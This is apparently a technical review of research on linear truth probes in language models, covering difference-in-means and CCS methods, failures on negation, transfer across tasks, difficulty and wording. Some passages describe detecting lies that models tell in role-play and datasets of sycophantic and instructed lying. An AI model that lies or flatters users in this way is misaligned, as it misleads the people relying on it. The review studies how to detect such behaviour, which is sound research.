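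On real activations, the choice of formula often matters less than the toy example suggests. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference in means on two models. For compassion, the two methods' axes had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in one model and 0.98 in the other. For honesty, it was 0.94 in the first model and 0.80 in the second, where the two groups overlapped more. That largest disagreement is about as big as the one in the toy example, where (2, 0) and (5, −4) have a similarity of 0.78.

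Logistic regression and the difference in means have similar accuracy. When Bürger and colleagues trained on all topics but one and tested on the one left out, logistic regression averaged 94.6% and the difference in means 92.2%. The test statements were similar in form to the training ones, and both sets included affirmative and negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods transferred about equally well in their two larger models, and that steering with the difference in means changed the model's true-or-false answers more.

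Changing the text around the examples can also change the axis. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed differences in means with seven types of prompt. The resulting axes for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but steered the model about equally well. The fact that an axis steers the model well is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the property along that direction.

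### A classifier without an axis

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier passes an activation through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, and a final sigmoid turns the last layer's output into a probability. For activations with 4,096 entries, the classifier has about 1.1 million fitted parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Different activations cause different units to output zero, so the direction that raises the score fastest varies with the activation. The classifier therefore gives no single direction to compare with another axis or use for steering.

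The extra flexibility of a small network also makes its success as a probe harder to interpret. Suppose a layer represents association (1 if close, −1 if not) and negation (−1 if negated, 1 if not), but not truth. In simple statements about cities, truth is the product of these two values, because an affirmative statement is true if the association is close and a negated one is true if it isn't. No weighted sum of the values separates true from false, but a small network can learn the product, and it would then classify the statements correctly by computing their truth itself.

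The classifier's 71% average on left-out topics came from layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. When given three or five labelled statements on the topic and asked whether another was true, OPT-6.7b itself reached only 54%, no better than the classifier trained on BERT's vectors. The 83% average came from layer 16 of LLaMA2-7b, with 69% on chemical elements and 92% on cities. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the models' training data contained more about cities than about elements or animals. These figures are slightly inflated because they are for whichever of the five layers scored best on the test topics. Azaria and Mitchell did not report a linear probe for comparison, so we can't tell how much the classifier's hidden layers helped.

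Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on text that OPT-6.7b had written. They gave the model a true statement, let it write the next one, and kept 245 factual claims, which three people checked. Slightly under half were true. The classifier's accuracy fell to 60% with layer 20 and was highest with layer 28, at 64%. Much of the loss came from the threshold, because the classifier labelled about 70% of the claims true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the claims to choose a new threshold, which averaged 0.88 for layer 28, and accuracy on the remaining claims rose to 71%. Some of the labels were debatable. For example, all three people marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter.

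### Fitting from pairs without truth labels

Other methods replace the truth labels with matched pairs, such as Burns and colleagues' questions answered both "Yes" and "No". The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the word from the activations, Burns and colleagues subtracted the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for the "No" activations.

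The simplest method subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. If truth is the main remaining difference within pairs, this component should correspond to truth. Pairing matters because truth accounts for little of the variation in raw activations. In Bürger and colleagues' data, the two leading truth-related components accounted for only about 10% of that variation.

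Researchers centre the differences in several ways, and a mistake can remove the property they want. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that centres the differences before finding the component. Suppose every difference runs from the false text to the true one, and the differences are (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). Centring subtracts their mean, (2, 0), and leaves only variation along the second coordinate. This problem disappears if the order within pairs is mixed, as when "Yes" is sometimes the true answer and sometimes the false one. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a version that instead subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations. Every pair then contributes its half-difference once with each sign, so the order within pairs doesn't matter.

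The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same line. *EasySteer* projects the positive and negative examples onto it and flips the component if the positive ones average lower, while the paper on code correctness chooses the sign by majority vote over labelled examples. Both methods need some labels. The difference in means already has a sign, because it points from the mean of the negative examples to the mean of the positive ones.

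Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is Burns and colleagues' main method. It fits a linear probe that gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is. For each pair it adds two penalties:

- consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the loss also includes a confidence penalty, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is low. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency penalty is 0.01 and the confidence penalty is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the total is 0.25. After training, the probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first example.

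Training can produce different probes depending on its random starting point, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest penalty. A probe that calls every true text false and every false text true has nearly the same penalty as a correct one, so training does not rule it out. For their evaluation, they scored the probe's answers both as given and reversed and used the higher accuracy, so no reported accuracy could fall below 50%. They suggest that the logic of "and" could in principle determine which answer means "true" without labels.

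CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, only about a point above the first principal component (70.1%), despite its more elaborate objective. The models' own answers, adjusted to balance them, averaged 67.2%. Logistic regression trained on truth labels did much better, at 83.7%.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined why CCS needs its confidence penalty. They used a version of the penalty that accepts very high probabilities as well as very low ones, and tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model with five datasets on which CCS works well. Average accuracy was 60 to 70% with only the consistency penalty and 81 to 100% with only the confidence penalty. They then used the consistency penalty alone, but prevented the probe from always answering 0.5 by fixing the length of the axis and removing directions in which the training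 data don't vary. Accuracy was still only 58 to 77%, which suggests that the confidence penalty does more than rule out that solution.

They explain that consistency is trivial along a direction in which activations barely vary, because both probabilities are then close to 0.5 and add up to about one, regardless of the texts' content. The confidence penalty pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, which often include truth. They argue that the probe should look for a direction in which the sum of a pair's two activations is small relative to how much the activations vary.

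This relative version has an exact solution. Let the rows of X⁺ be the centred "Yes" activations, the rows of X⁻ the "No" activations, and X both stacked together. The sum C = X⁺ + X⁻ keeps what the texts in each pair have in common. Schouten and Bloem solve the eigenproblem

(CᵀC − XᵀX)n = λn

and take the direction n with the most negative λ. An eigenproblem asks for the directions that a matrix only stretches or flips, and standard software finds them all at once, without random starts. Multiplying out the terms shows that n minimises the sum, over all pairs, of (n·x⁺)(n·x⁻). This product is negative when the two texts in a pair fall on opposite sides of zero, and large when they do so by a wide margin.

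Unlike the eigenproblem, the principal component of the differences doesn't select only for opposition between the two activations, because the variance of a difference also grows when they vary independently. Suppose truth is 1 in one text of each pair and −1 in the other, while a second coordinate is 4 or −4 at random in each text. The differences have a variance of 4 along truth and 32 along the second coordinate, so the principal component follows the second coordinate. The product of a pair's two values averages −1 along truth and 0 along the second coordinate, so the eigenproblem finds truth. This may explain Schouten and Bloem's results when they used the activation at the full stop. On statements about cities, the first principal component was 51% accurate and the eigenproblem 99%. The second principal component was 97% accurate, so the differences did vary with truth, but they varied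 more along another direction.

Where CCS gave stable results, solving the eigenproblem gave almost exactly the same ones. On one dataset where CCS was unstable, it scored between 48% and 94% over 30 random starts, with a median of 93%, while the eigenproblem scored 89%. The eigenproblem's advantage on that dataset is that it always returns the same answer, though not the best one.

The eigenproblem's solution is still a compromise between the direction that classifies statements and the direction that turns a false statement into a true one. These two directions coincide only if the other features are perpendicular to truth. Schouten and Bloem hoped to find them separately, by minimising variation in the sums for one and maximising variation in the differences for the other, but both problems have the same solutions. In the nuisance example, when both texts in a pair share the same nuisance,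 the eigenproblem gives about (1, −0.88). This is close to the direction of the corrected weights (5, −4) and classifies all four centres correctly, but it isn't the truth direction (1, 0).

The eigenvalues also help to check the contrast set. If the pairs differ in only one property, one eigenvalue should stand out from the rest, as it did for a set of product reviews. For COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, two stood out because the pairs differed in more than one way. The leading direction separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, such as dinner guests being gracious or going hungry, and was 53% accurate at picking the right answer. The second direction was 70% accurate. Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples to identify sentiment, and they needed the truth labels to recognise that the second direction was more useful.

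## Truth axes under negation and other logical changes

A probe that detects truth should give opposite labels to "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann checked whether Azaria and Mitchell's classifier does this. They rebuilt it on LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters, and added 10,000 statements about capital cities to the original six topics. The rebuilt probes were 69% to 97% accurate on topics left out of training. They then negated statements about science facts and companies, and used these to test probes trained on the other topics, which contain few negations.

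| Layer (of 60) | Science facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |

About half of the negated facts were true, so an accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, and reversing every verdict would have raised it to 63%. Accuracy on negated company statements was 43% to 56%. If anything, these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because each comes from the best of ten probes.

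For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative science facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on negated facts was still only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not elsewhere.

However, the negated statements made up only about 3% of the roughly 16,600 training examples, so a classifier could still rely mainly on a feature that tracks truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. Training on the affirmative facts may also have hurt accuracy on their negations, because a flexible classifier that memorised "The earth orbits the sun" as true would probably label the negated sentence true as well.

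Contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels, did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann paired each statement with its negation, and the probes mostly learned to detect the negation. At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.035. These add up to about one and are far from 0.5, which is all the method requires. But only about half of each group is true, so accuracy was 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

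Subtracting each group's mean activation was meant to prevent this, and it does stop a linear probe from giving one group higher raw scores on average. But the probe behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, so it can still distinguish the groups by how their activations vary. The researchers say their other set-ups gave similar results.

### Transfer between kinds of statement

Marks and Tegmark responded with simpler statements and a newer model, LLaMA-2, in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). They trained probes on one or two sets of statements at a time and tested them on all the others. The probes transferred better in the larger models, and when the training data included statements together with their opposites.

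Adding negated statements about cities to the affirmative ones in the training data helped mainly with negated statements about Spanish words. Levinstein and Herrmann had failed to get this kind of improvement, in which negated examples on one topic correct the classifications on another. Negated statements made up 3% of their training data, compared with half here.

In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish statements correctly with all three of Marks and Tegmark's fitting methods. The two kinds of statement share no topic or template, so the probes can't have relied on wording. But a probe for probable text also does well on the Spanish statements, so this test doesn't separate truth from probability. In the smallest model, the number comparisons grouped by surface features,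 such as whether the word "eighty" appeared.

The researchers could not explain one exception. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference in means between true and false statements performed poorly when they computed it from affirmative and negated city statements together. The same method worked well with the number comparisons.

### An axis for truth and an axis that flips

These results left open whether a model has one truth axis for all statements, or one for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues studied this with six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version. One of the twelve datasets, the negated science facts, came from Levinstein and Herrmann. Bürger and colleagues' main results come from layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

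In the approximation described earlier, μᵢ + τt_G + τpt_P, true and false statements differ only in the sign of τ, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. For affirmative statements, the difference between the true and false means is therefore

t_A = 2(t_G + t_P),

and for negated statements it is

t_N = 2(t_G − t_P).

t_G points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and the opposite way in negated ones. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) does the calculation in reverse. It writes each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false), computes t_A and t_N as differences in means, and obtains t_G from their sum and t_P from their difference.

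The formulas also predict when a probe trained only on affirmative statements will fail. Its average score for true negated statements minus its average for false ones is

t_A · t_N = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe ranks negated statements correctly on average. If t_P is longer, it ranks them in reverse, and if the two are equally long, it doesn't separate true negated statements from false ones. This holds even if the two axes aren't perpendicular.

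In the Llama 3 model, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 over affirmative and negated statements together. On topics left out of training, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. t_P therefore differs from an axis for the word "not", which would score true and false statements the same. In simple sentences, t_P behaves like a measure of how closely two things are associated, such as a city and its country.

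"Smaller than" statements separated along t_G but not along t_P, so the model does not seem to process "smaller than" as the negation of "larger than". Bürger and colleagues give this as their reason for describing activations with t_G and t_P instead of one axis for affirmative statements and one for negated ones.

To look for further axes, they averaged the centred activations of the true statements and of the false statements in each set, then computed the principal components of these averages. The first two explained more than 60% of the variation and had cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 with t_G and t_P. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations produced no third component of comparable size.

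True and false statements can differ along more than these two axes. When the researchers removed both axes from the activations, true and false statements about cities were still separable along another direction, which didn't work for other topics. They therefore recommend training on equal numbers of statements from each topic, so that topic-specific features have less influence on t_G.

They also built a classifier, TTPD, which scores each statement along t_G and along a second axis that separates affirmative from negated sentences. It then fits a logistic regression to both scores, because the best threshold along t_G differs slightly between the two groups. On held-out topics, TTPD was 93.9% accurate, about the same as ordinary logistic regression on the same balanced data. A standard probe therefore handles negation without modelling t_P if its training data include enough negations.

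TTPD outperformed logistic regression on text that was less like the training data. It classified 98% to 99% of the number comparisons correctly, compared with 90% to 92%. Bürger and colleagues also tested it on 104 replies the model gave in role-play, for example as an estate agent selling a house with termites. TTPD told lies from truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Most of the lies came from prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, so the classifiers may partly have detected that reason rather than the lie. The researchers could check this on only six honest replies to such prompts, of which TTPD classified 82% correctly on average.

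### How the axes change across layers

All these measurements on the Llama 3 model come from a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a closely related model with 32 layers. Probes for affirmative city statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated city statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and ranked true statements above false ones only from the middle layers onwards.

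They then measured how much of the truth-related variation each axis explained.

| Layer | Along t_P | Along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 38% | about 10% |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% |
| 16 | declining | larger than t_P |

These shares fit the formula for t_A · t_N. If the axes are perpendicular, each share is proportional to the squared length of its axis, so at layer 7 t_P is about twice as long as t_G and an affirmative probe should invert on negated statements. At layer 12 the two axes are equally long, so the probe should be nearly useless on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues did find that true and false negated statements did not separate along the affirmative axis at layer 12.

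Poulis and colleagues conclude that having two equally prominent axes is a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a general property of how models represent truth. This agrees with the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of a 13-billion-parameter model, but Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### Differences between models

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that the failure on negation comes from the language model, not the probe. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements, for six topics and eight Llama models. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

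By this measure, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of that model. In the more capable models, a small neural network of the type Levinstein and Herrmann had used gave nearly the same results as the other three kinds of probe, so a stronger probe would probably not have helped.

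An AUROC above 0.5 is a very weak test, however, because a probe that scores 0.55 is of little use. The researchers also probed only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two axes equally strong. Affirmative probes should score near 0.5 there, so small differences between topics determine which ones count as successes.

A model that fails at the chosen layer may still have a consistent axis at a later one. Poulis and colleagues report strong transfer among affirmative, negated and combined city statements in all four models they tested, the smallest of which has 2 billion parameters. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a consistent axis exists, though these models are newer than Llama-2-7B, so capability could still explain part of the difference.

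### Conjunctions, disjunctions and questions

Truth probes usually do well on statements joined by "and" or "or". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on joined pairs of affirmative statements. All four kinds of probe transferred to conjunctions and disjunctions, though they did worse on disjunctions for three of the six topics.

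Conjunctions and disjunctions are a much easier test than negation, because a probe could pass by counting pairs of closely associated names. "It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany" contains two such pairs. A conjunction is true when both of its pairs belong together, and a disjunction is true when at least one does. Ranking the statements by this count would therefore give an AUROC of 1 on either set, without any information about what "and" and "or" mean.

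There is some evidence that the probes use more than this count. When Bürger and colleagues added negated statements to the training data, true and false conjunctions and disjunctions separated better. The negated statements weaken the influence of association on the axis, which should not have helped if association were all that mattered in these sentences.

Truth axes also carry over to questions with proposed answers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* applied its statement probes to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, using one right and one wrong answer per question. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. Showing the model example questions first usually helped, and giving three of the five examples wrong answers made almost no difference.

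The researchers also used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Before filtering, 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of the accepted ones were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones. So the axis carries useful information about answers, but the probe still accepted most of the wrong ones.

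### How far the objection has been met

The strongest part of Levinstein and Herrmann's result, that probes do poorly on negations even after training on some, does not hold in general. Bürger and colleagues showed that an axis fitted to balanced data works on the negations of topics it was not trained on, using a set that included the original negated science facts. Such an axis also works in a larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G in Qwen3-32B using statements about cities and Spanish words and their negations. The AUROC was 1.0 within both the affirmative statements and the negated ones. On 200 held-out statements, the same axis scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model.

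It is less clear why the original probes failed so badly, because none of these studies retested LLaMA 30b. The inversion in early layers can't be the whole explanation, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed only late layers (52, 56 and 60). *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which may be relevant, found that Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B often answer questions involving negation incorrectly, although some of their internal components process it correctly. The errors come from late-layer attention components that promote simple shortcuts, and switching these components off greatly improves the answers. If LLaMA 30b has similar shortcuts, its late layers would be a bad place to look for a truth axis.

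The weaker objection, that a probe trained on affirmative statements may fail on negated ones, still holds, even beyond the early layers. *Represented but misread* (2026) probed several models two thirds of the way through their layers. It measured separation by d′, the difference between the average scores of true and false statements, in standard deviations. A negative d′ means that false statements scored higher on average. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, before instruction training, probes trained on simple statements had a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43 on negated statements about geography. After fine-tuning on example responses, the values were +0.69 and +3.05.

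Other probes could decode the truth of every negated statement in both base models, so the information was present despite the inversion. The inversion may even reflect how the models behave. When the researchers asked the Apertus base model about the negated statements directly, its answers also ranked them in reverse, with a d′ of −0.88. They did not check whether the probe and the answers were wrong on the same statements, which would help show whether the inverted axis is related to how the model answers.

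## Truth axes across tasks, difficulty, wording and context

An axis fitted to simple statements and their negations also works on new topics and, less well, on some exam and trivia questions. A probe used in practice to check a model's output would also have to handle summaries, biology answers and arithmetic. Researchers disagree about whether one axis could cover all these tasks or each task has its own.

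### Training on many tasks at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for a single boundary between correct and incorrect text. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They trained on the 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on the eight from the other three (short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion). Each example paired a question or text with a right or wrong answer. Multiple-choice datasets already contain wrong answers, and GPT-4 wrote convincing ones for most of the other datasets.

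The researchers trained their probe on the outputs of selected attention heads instead of a whole layer's activations. Llama-2-7B-chat has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers. They trained a trial probe on each of the 1,024 heads, kept the one or two best heads for each training dataset, and joined those heads' outputs into one vector for the final probe. This raised accuracy by at least three points over using layer activations, but the resulting axis spans many layers.

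They first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common human falsehoods. It was 82.3% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but only 54.4% accurate on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3%. Training on many datasets did much better:

| Method | Trained on other tasks only | With related datasets added | With the test dataset added |
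|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.2% | 71.4% | 79.1% |
| Difference in means | 70.5% | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| Asking the model | 64.8% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7% | 76.1% | 85.2% |

(When the researchers asked the model, the columns show where the worked examples in the prompt came from.)

Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The difference-in-means probe reached 77.1% accuracy in Mistral-7B and 73.9% in Llama-2-13B-chat. Simply asking Llama-2-13B-chat gave 72.7%, so the probe added little for that model.

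Liu and colleagues conclude that a universal boundary may exist. An accuracy of 70% on unfamiliar tasks shows that some signal carries over, but that signal may not all come from truth. If GPT-4 wrote the false answers in both the training and the test datasets, a probe could gain some accuracy by recognising GPT-4's style. Some cues are clearly specific to one dataset. On XSum, a set of news summaries, logistic regression scored 64.0% without XSum in its training data and 90.2% with it.

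### Nearly perpendicular axes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They probed each model on its own answers, which another language model marked right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. Their seven datasets cover general knowledge, questions about a passage, biology and mathematical word problems. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, and Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

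Logistic regression probes transferred among three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but those for biology and mathematics worked poorly elsewhere. The axes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Pairs with more similar axes also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, but similarity accounts for only about 35% of the variation in transfer. Azizian and colleagues nonetheless attribute the failures to the angle between the axes.

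They call a similarity below 0.5 "near-orthogonal", but this is a loose threshold because it includes axes just over 60 degrees apart. Random directions are much closer to perpendicular, so even a similarity of 0.3 would be evidence that two axes have something in common. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower similarities between axes for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most were between −0.17 and 0.17, and none was above 0.31.

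Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which give most entries of the activation a weight of zero. For most pairs of tasks, less than 15% of the entries with nonzero weights overlapped. This is limited evidence that the tasks represent truth differently, because several entries can carry the same information, and two sparse probes could use different entries for the same signal.

To find out whether a mixture of tasks would help, they trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh. Performance dropped substantially on every dataset. They then used the seventh dataset's labels to find the weighted sum of the other six axes that worked best on it. Even this sum did worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh dataset, so the best axis for a task has a part that the other tasks' axes don't supply.

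That result doesn't rule out a component that the axes share, and neither does another of the researchers' arguments. Training one probe on all seven datasets worked about as well as adding up seven separate axes, and they reason that overlapping axes would have interfered with each other in the sum. But adding axes that share a component pointing the same way would strengthen that component.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues' logistic regression also lost ten points when the test tasks were excluded from its training data, and they used 41 training datasets, compared with six for Azizian and colleagues. Both sets of results are consistent with truth axes that have a part shared across tasks and a larger task-specific part.

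### What the angle between two axes can show

Two axes can be almost perpendicular and still share a component. For example, suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first tracks truth in tasks A and B, the second only in task A, and the third only in task B.

| Task | Mean of true examples | Mean of false examples | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3, 0) | (−1, −3, 0) | (2, 6, 0) |
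| B | (1, 0, 3) | (−1, 0, −3) | (2, 0, 6) |

The two axes have a cosine similarity of 4/40 = 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees. But if the first coordinate has no noise, the axis (1, 0, 0) classifies every example in both tasks correctly. In general, if each axis is the sum of a shared part g and a specific part s, and all the parts are perpendicular, the similarity is |g|²/(|g|² + |s|²). It is 0.1 when the specific parts are three times as long as the shared part.

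Transfer can fail in the same situation. If the second coordinate varies at random in task B, with a standard deviation of 3, the axis from task A mostly picks up this noise, and its AUROC on task B is only 0.56. So a shared axis may exist even when the cosine is small or transfer is poor. Negation was a real example of this earlier. Around layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an axis for affirmative statements almost completely fails to separate true negated statements from false ones, although a third axis works for both kinds of statement.

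Training a probe on both tasks together can find a shared axis, but success on those two tasks doesn't prove that one exists. Suppose there is no shared coordinate, and true examples average (0, 3, 0) in task A and (0, 0, 3) in task B, while false examples average the negatives of these. If each task's unused coordinate stays near zero, the axis (0, 1, 1) classifies both tasks correctly by adding two unrelated signals. It is better to test the probe on a task that wasn't used in training, where such a sum should fail. Liu and colleagues did this, so their score of 70% is better evidence for a shared component than a higher score on familiar tasks would be.

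### A range from general to specific

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that models have both kinds of axis, along with others that work for some groups of tasks. They used five types of statement. Another model generated the first four, and the ethical ones come from an existing dataset:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
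- logical, about what follows from what
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical, where the label marks acceptable behaviour instead of truth

Ying and colleagues added two datasets about lying. In the first, the model answers science and mathematics questions, then answers them again after reading a biography of a user who claims expertise and prefers a particular option. An answer counts as a sycophantic lie if the model changes it to match the user's. The second dataset uses Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, but the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. They call this "expectation-inverted" lying because a true statement violates the user's expectation and so counts as the lie.

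In Llama-3.3-70B, logistic regression probes had AUROCs above 0.95 within each dataset and transferred well among the five types of statement. The same probes scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each of them as the best individual probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that general axes exist even where transfer between pairs of datasets fails.

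It is less clear what such an axis measures. In the expectation-inverted data, the labels are the opposite of the sentences' truth values, so a probe that matches the labels on every dataset cannot be detecting literal truth alone. The axis could also be a sum of specific signals, as in the toy example, and Ying and colleagues raise this possibility.

They also explain why the ordinary cosine predicts transfer poorly. Their activations have 8,192 entries but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. Along the others, an axis can have any weight without much effect on its scores. For example, (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.04, but if activations hardly vary in the last two coordinates, both axes give nearly the same score to every example. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

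cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

This measure, the Mahalanobis cosine, explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected because, with centred activations, the formula is the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same test examples. If the second probe is nearly perfect on those examples, a probe whose scores agree with it must also do well. The measure requires a probe trained on the test dataset, so it can't predict performance on a task without labels.

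To separate general axes from specific ones, the researchers trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this to get five mutually perpendicular axes, each accurate across the datasets. The first axis's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. Perpendicular axes can therefore separate the same labels on the same data, so a right angle between two axes doesn't mean they track different properties.

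Ying and colleagues then removed the general axes, and some that worked for only a few of the datasets, and fitted a new probe to each dataset. Each new probe was accurate on its own dataset and close to chance on the others. This is the best evidence for highly specific axes, because the researchers searched for them directly instead of inferring them from failed transfer.

Later training can change how general an axis is. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the experiment doesn't test whether the changed geometry affects behaviour.

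They tested whether the axes affect factual answers by steering Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 questions and measuring log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer). Axes for single datasets raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general axis lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, since a rise of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by only 1.05. The general axis was fitted partly to sycophancy data, which may explain the decrease.

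### Counting and multi-step arithmetic

These studies vary the subject and format of the task, and often its difficulty. To isolate difficulty, Poulis and colleagues used only statements about city locations and arithmetic, and increased the number of steps needed to check each one. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in the activations lies along the axis fitted to each task, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

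| Task | Example | Variation along the axis |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| Two-city list | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Five-city list | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | 0.7% |
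| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | 0.5% |

A probe trained on single facts transferred well to two-city lists but poorly to longer ones. Training on two-city lists didn't help much. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore hold information about whether the longer statements are true, but not along the axis for the shorter ones.

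The AUROC of probes trained and tested on lists of the same length fell from about 1.0 for two cities to about 0.8 for three, and changed little for four or five. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country named, much as it would for a conjunction, but with three or more it has to count how many are.

Arithmetic showed the same pattern. A probe trained on problems with one operation did much worse on problems with two and worse still on three. A probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. Yet the one-operation probe averaged 0.96 on single facts, negations and conjunctions about cities. Since it transferred better to geography than to two-operation arithmetic, subject matter was not the main obstacle here.

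Harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that length plays a part. They also didn't check whether the models could correctly classify these statements as true or false when asked. If a model can't calculate (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), its activations won't represent whether a statement about the result is true, so a probe can't detect it. The limit appeared in all four models they tested, but the largest has only 9 billion parameters, and larger models may handle more steps.

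### Instructions and changes of wording

Most truth probes read a statement that the model has been shown without any instruction. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that asks "Is the following correct?", gives the statement, and ends with "Answer:". For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the axis fitted with this prompt was almost perpendicular to the one fitted without it. In some layers, probes trained without the instruction on single facts or their negations did much worse when the prompt included it. Arithmetic probes also lost accuracy but didn't collapse.

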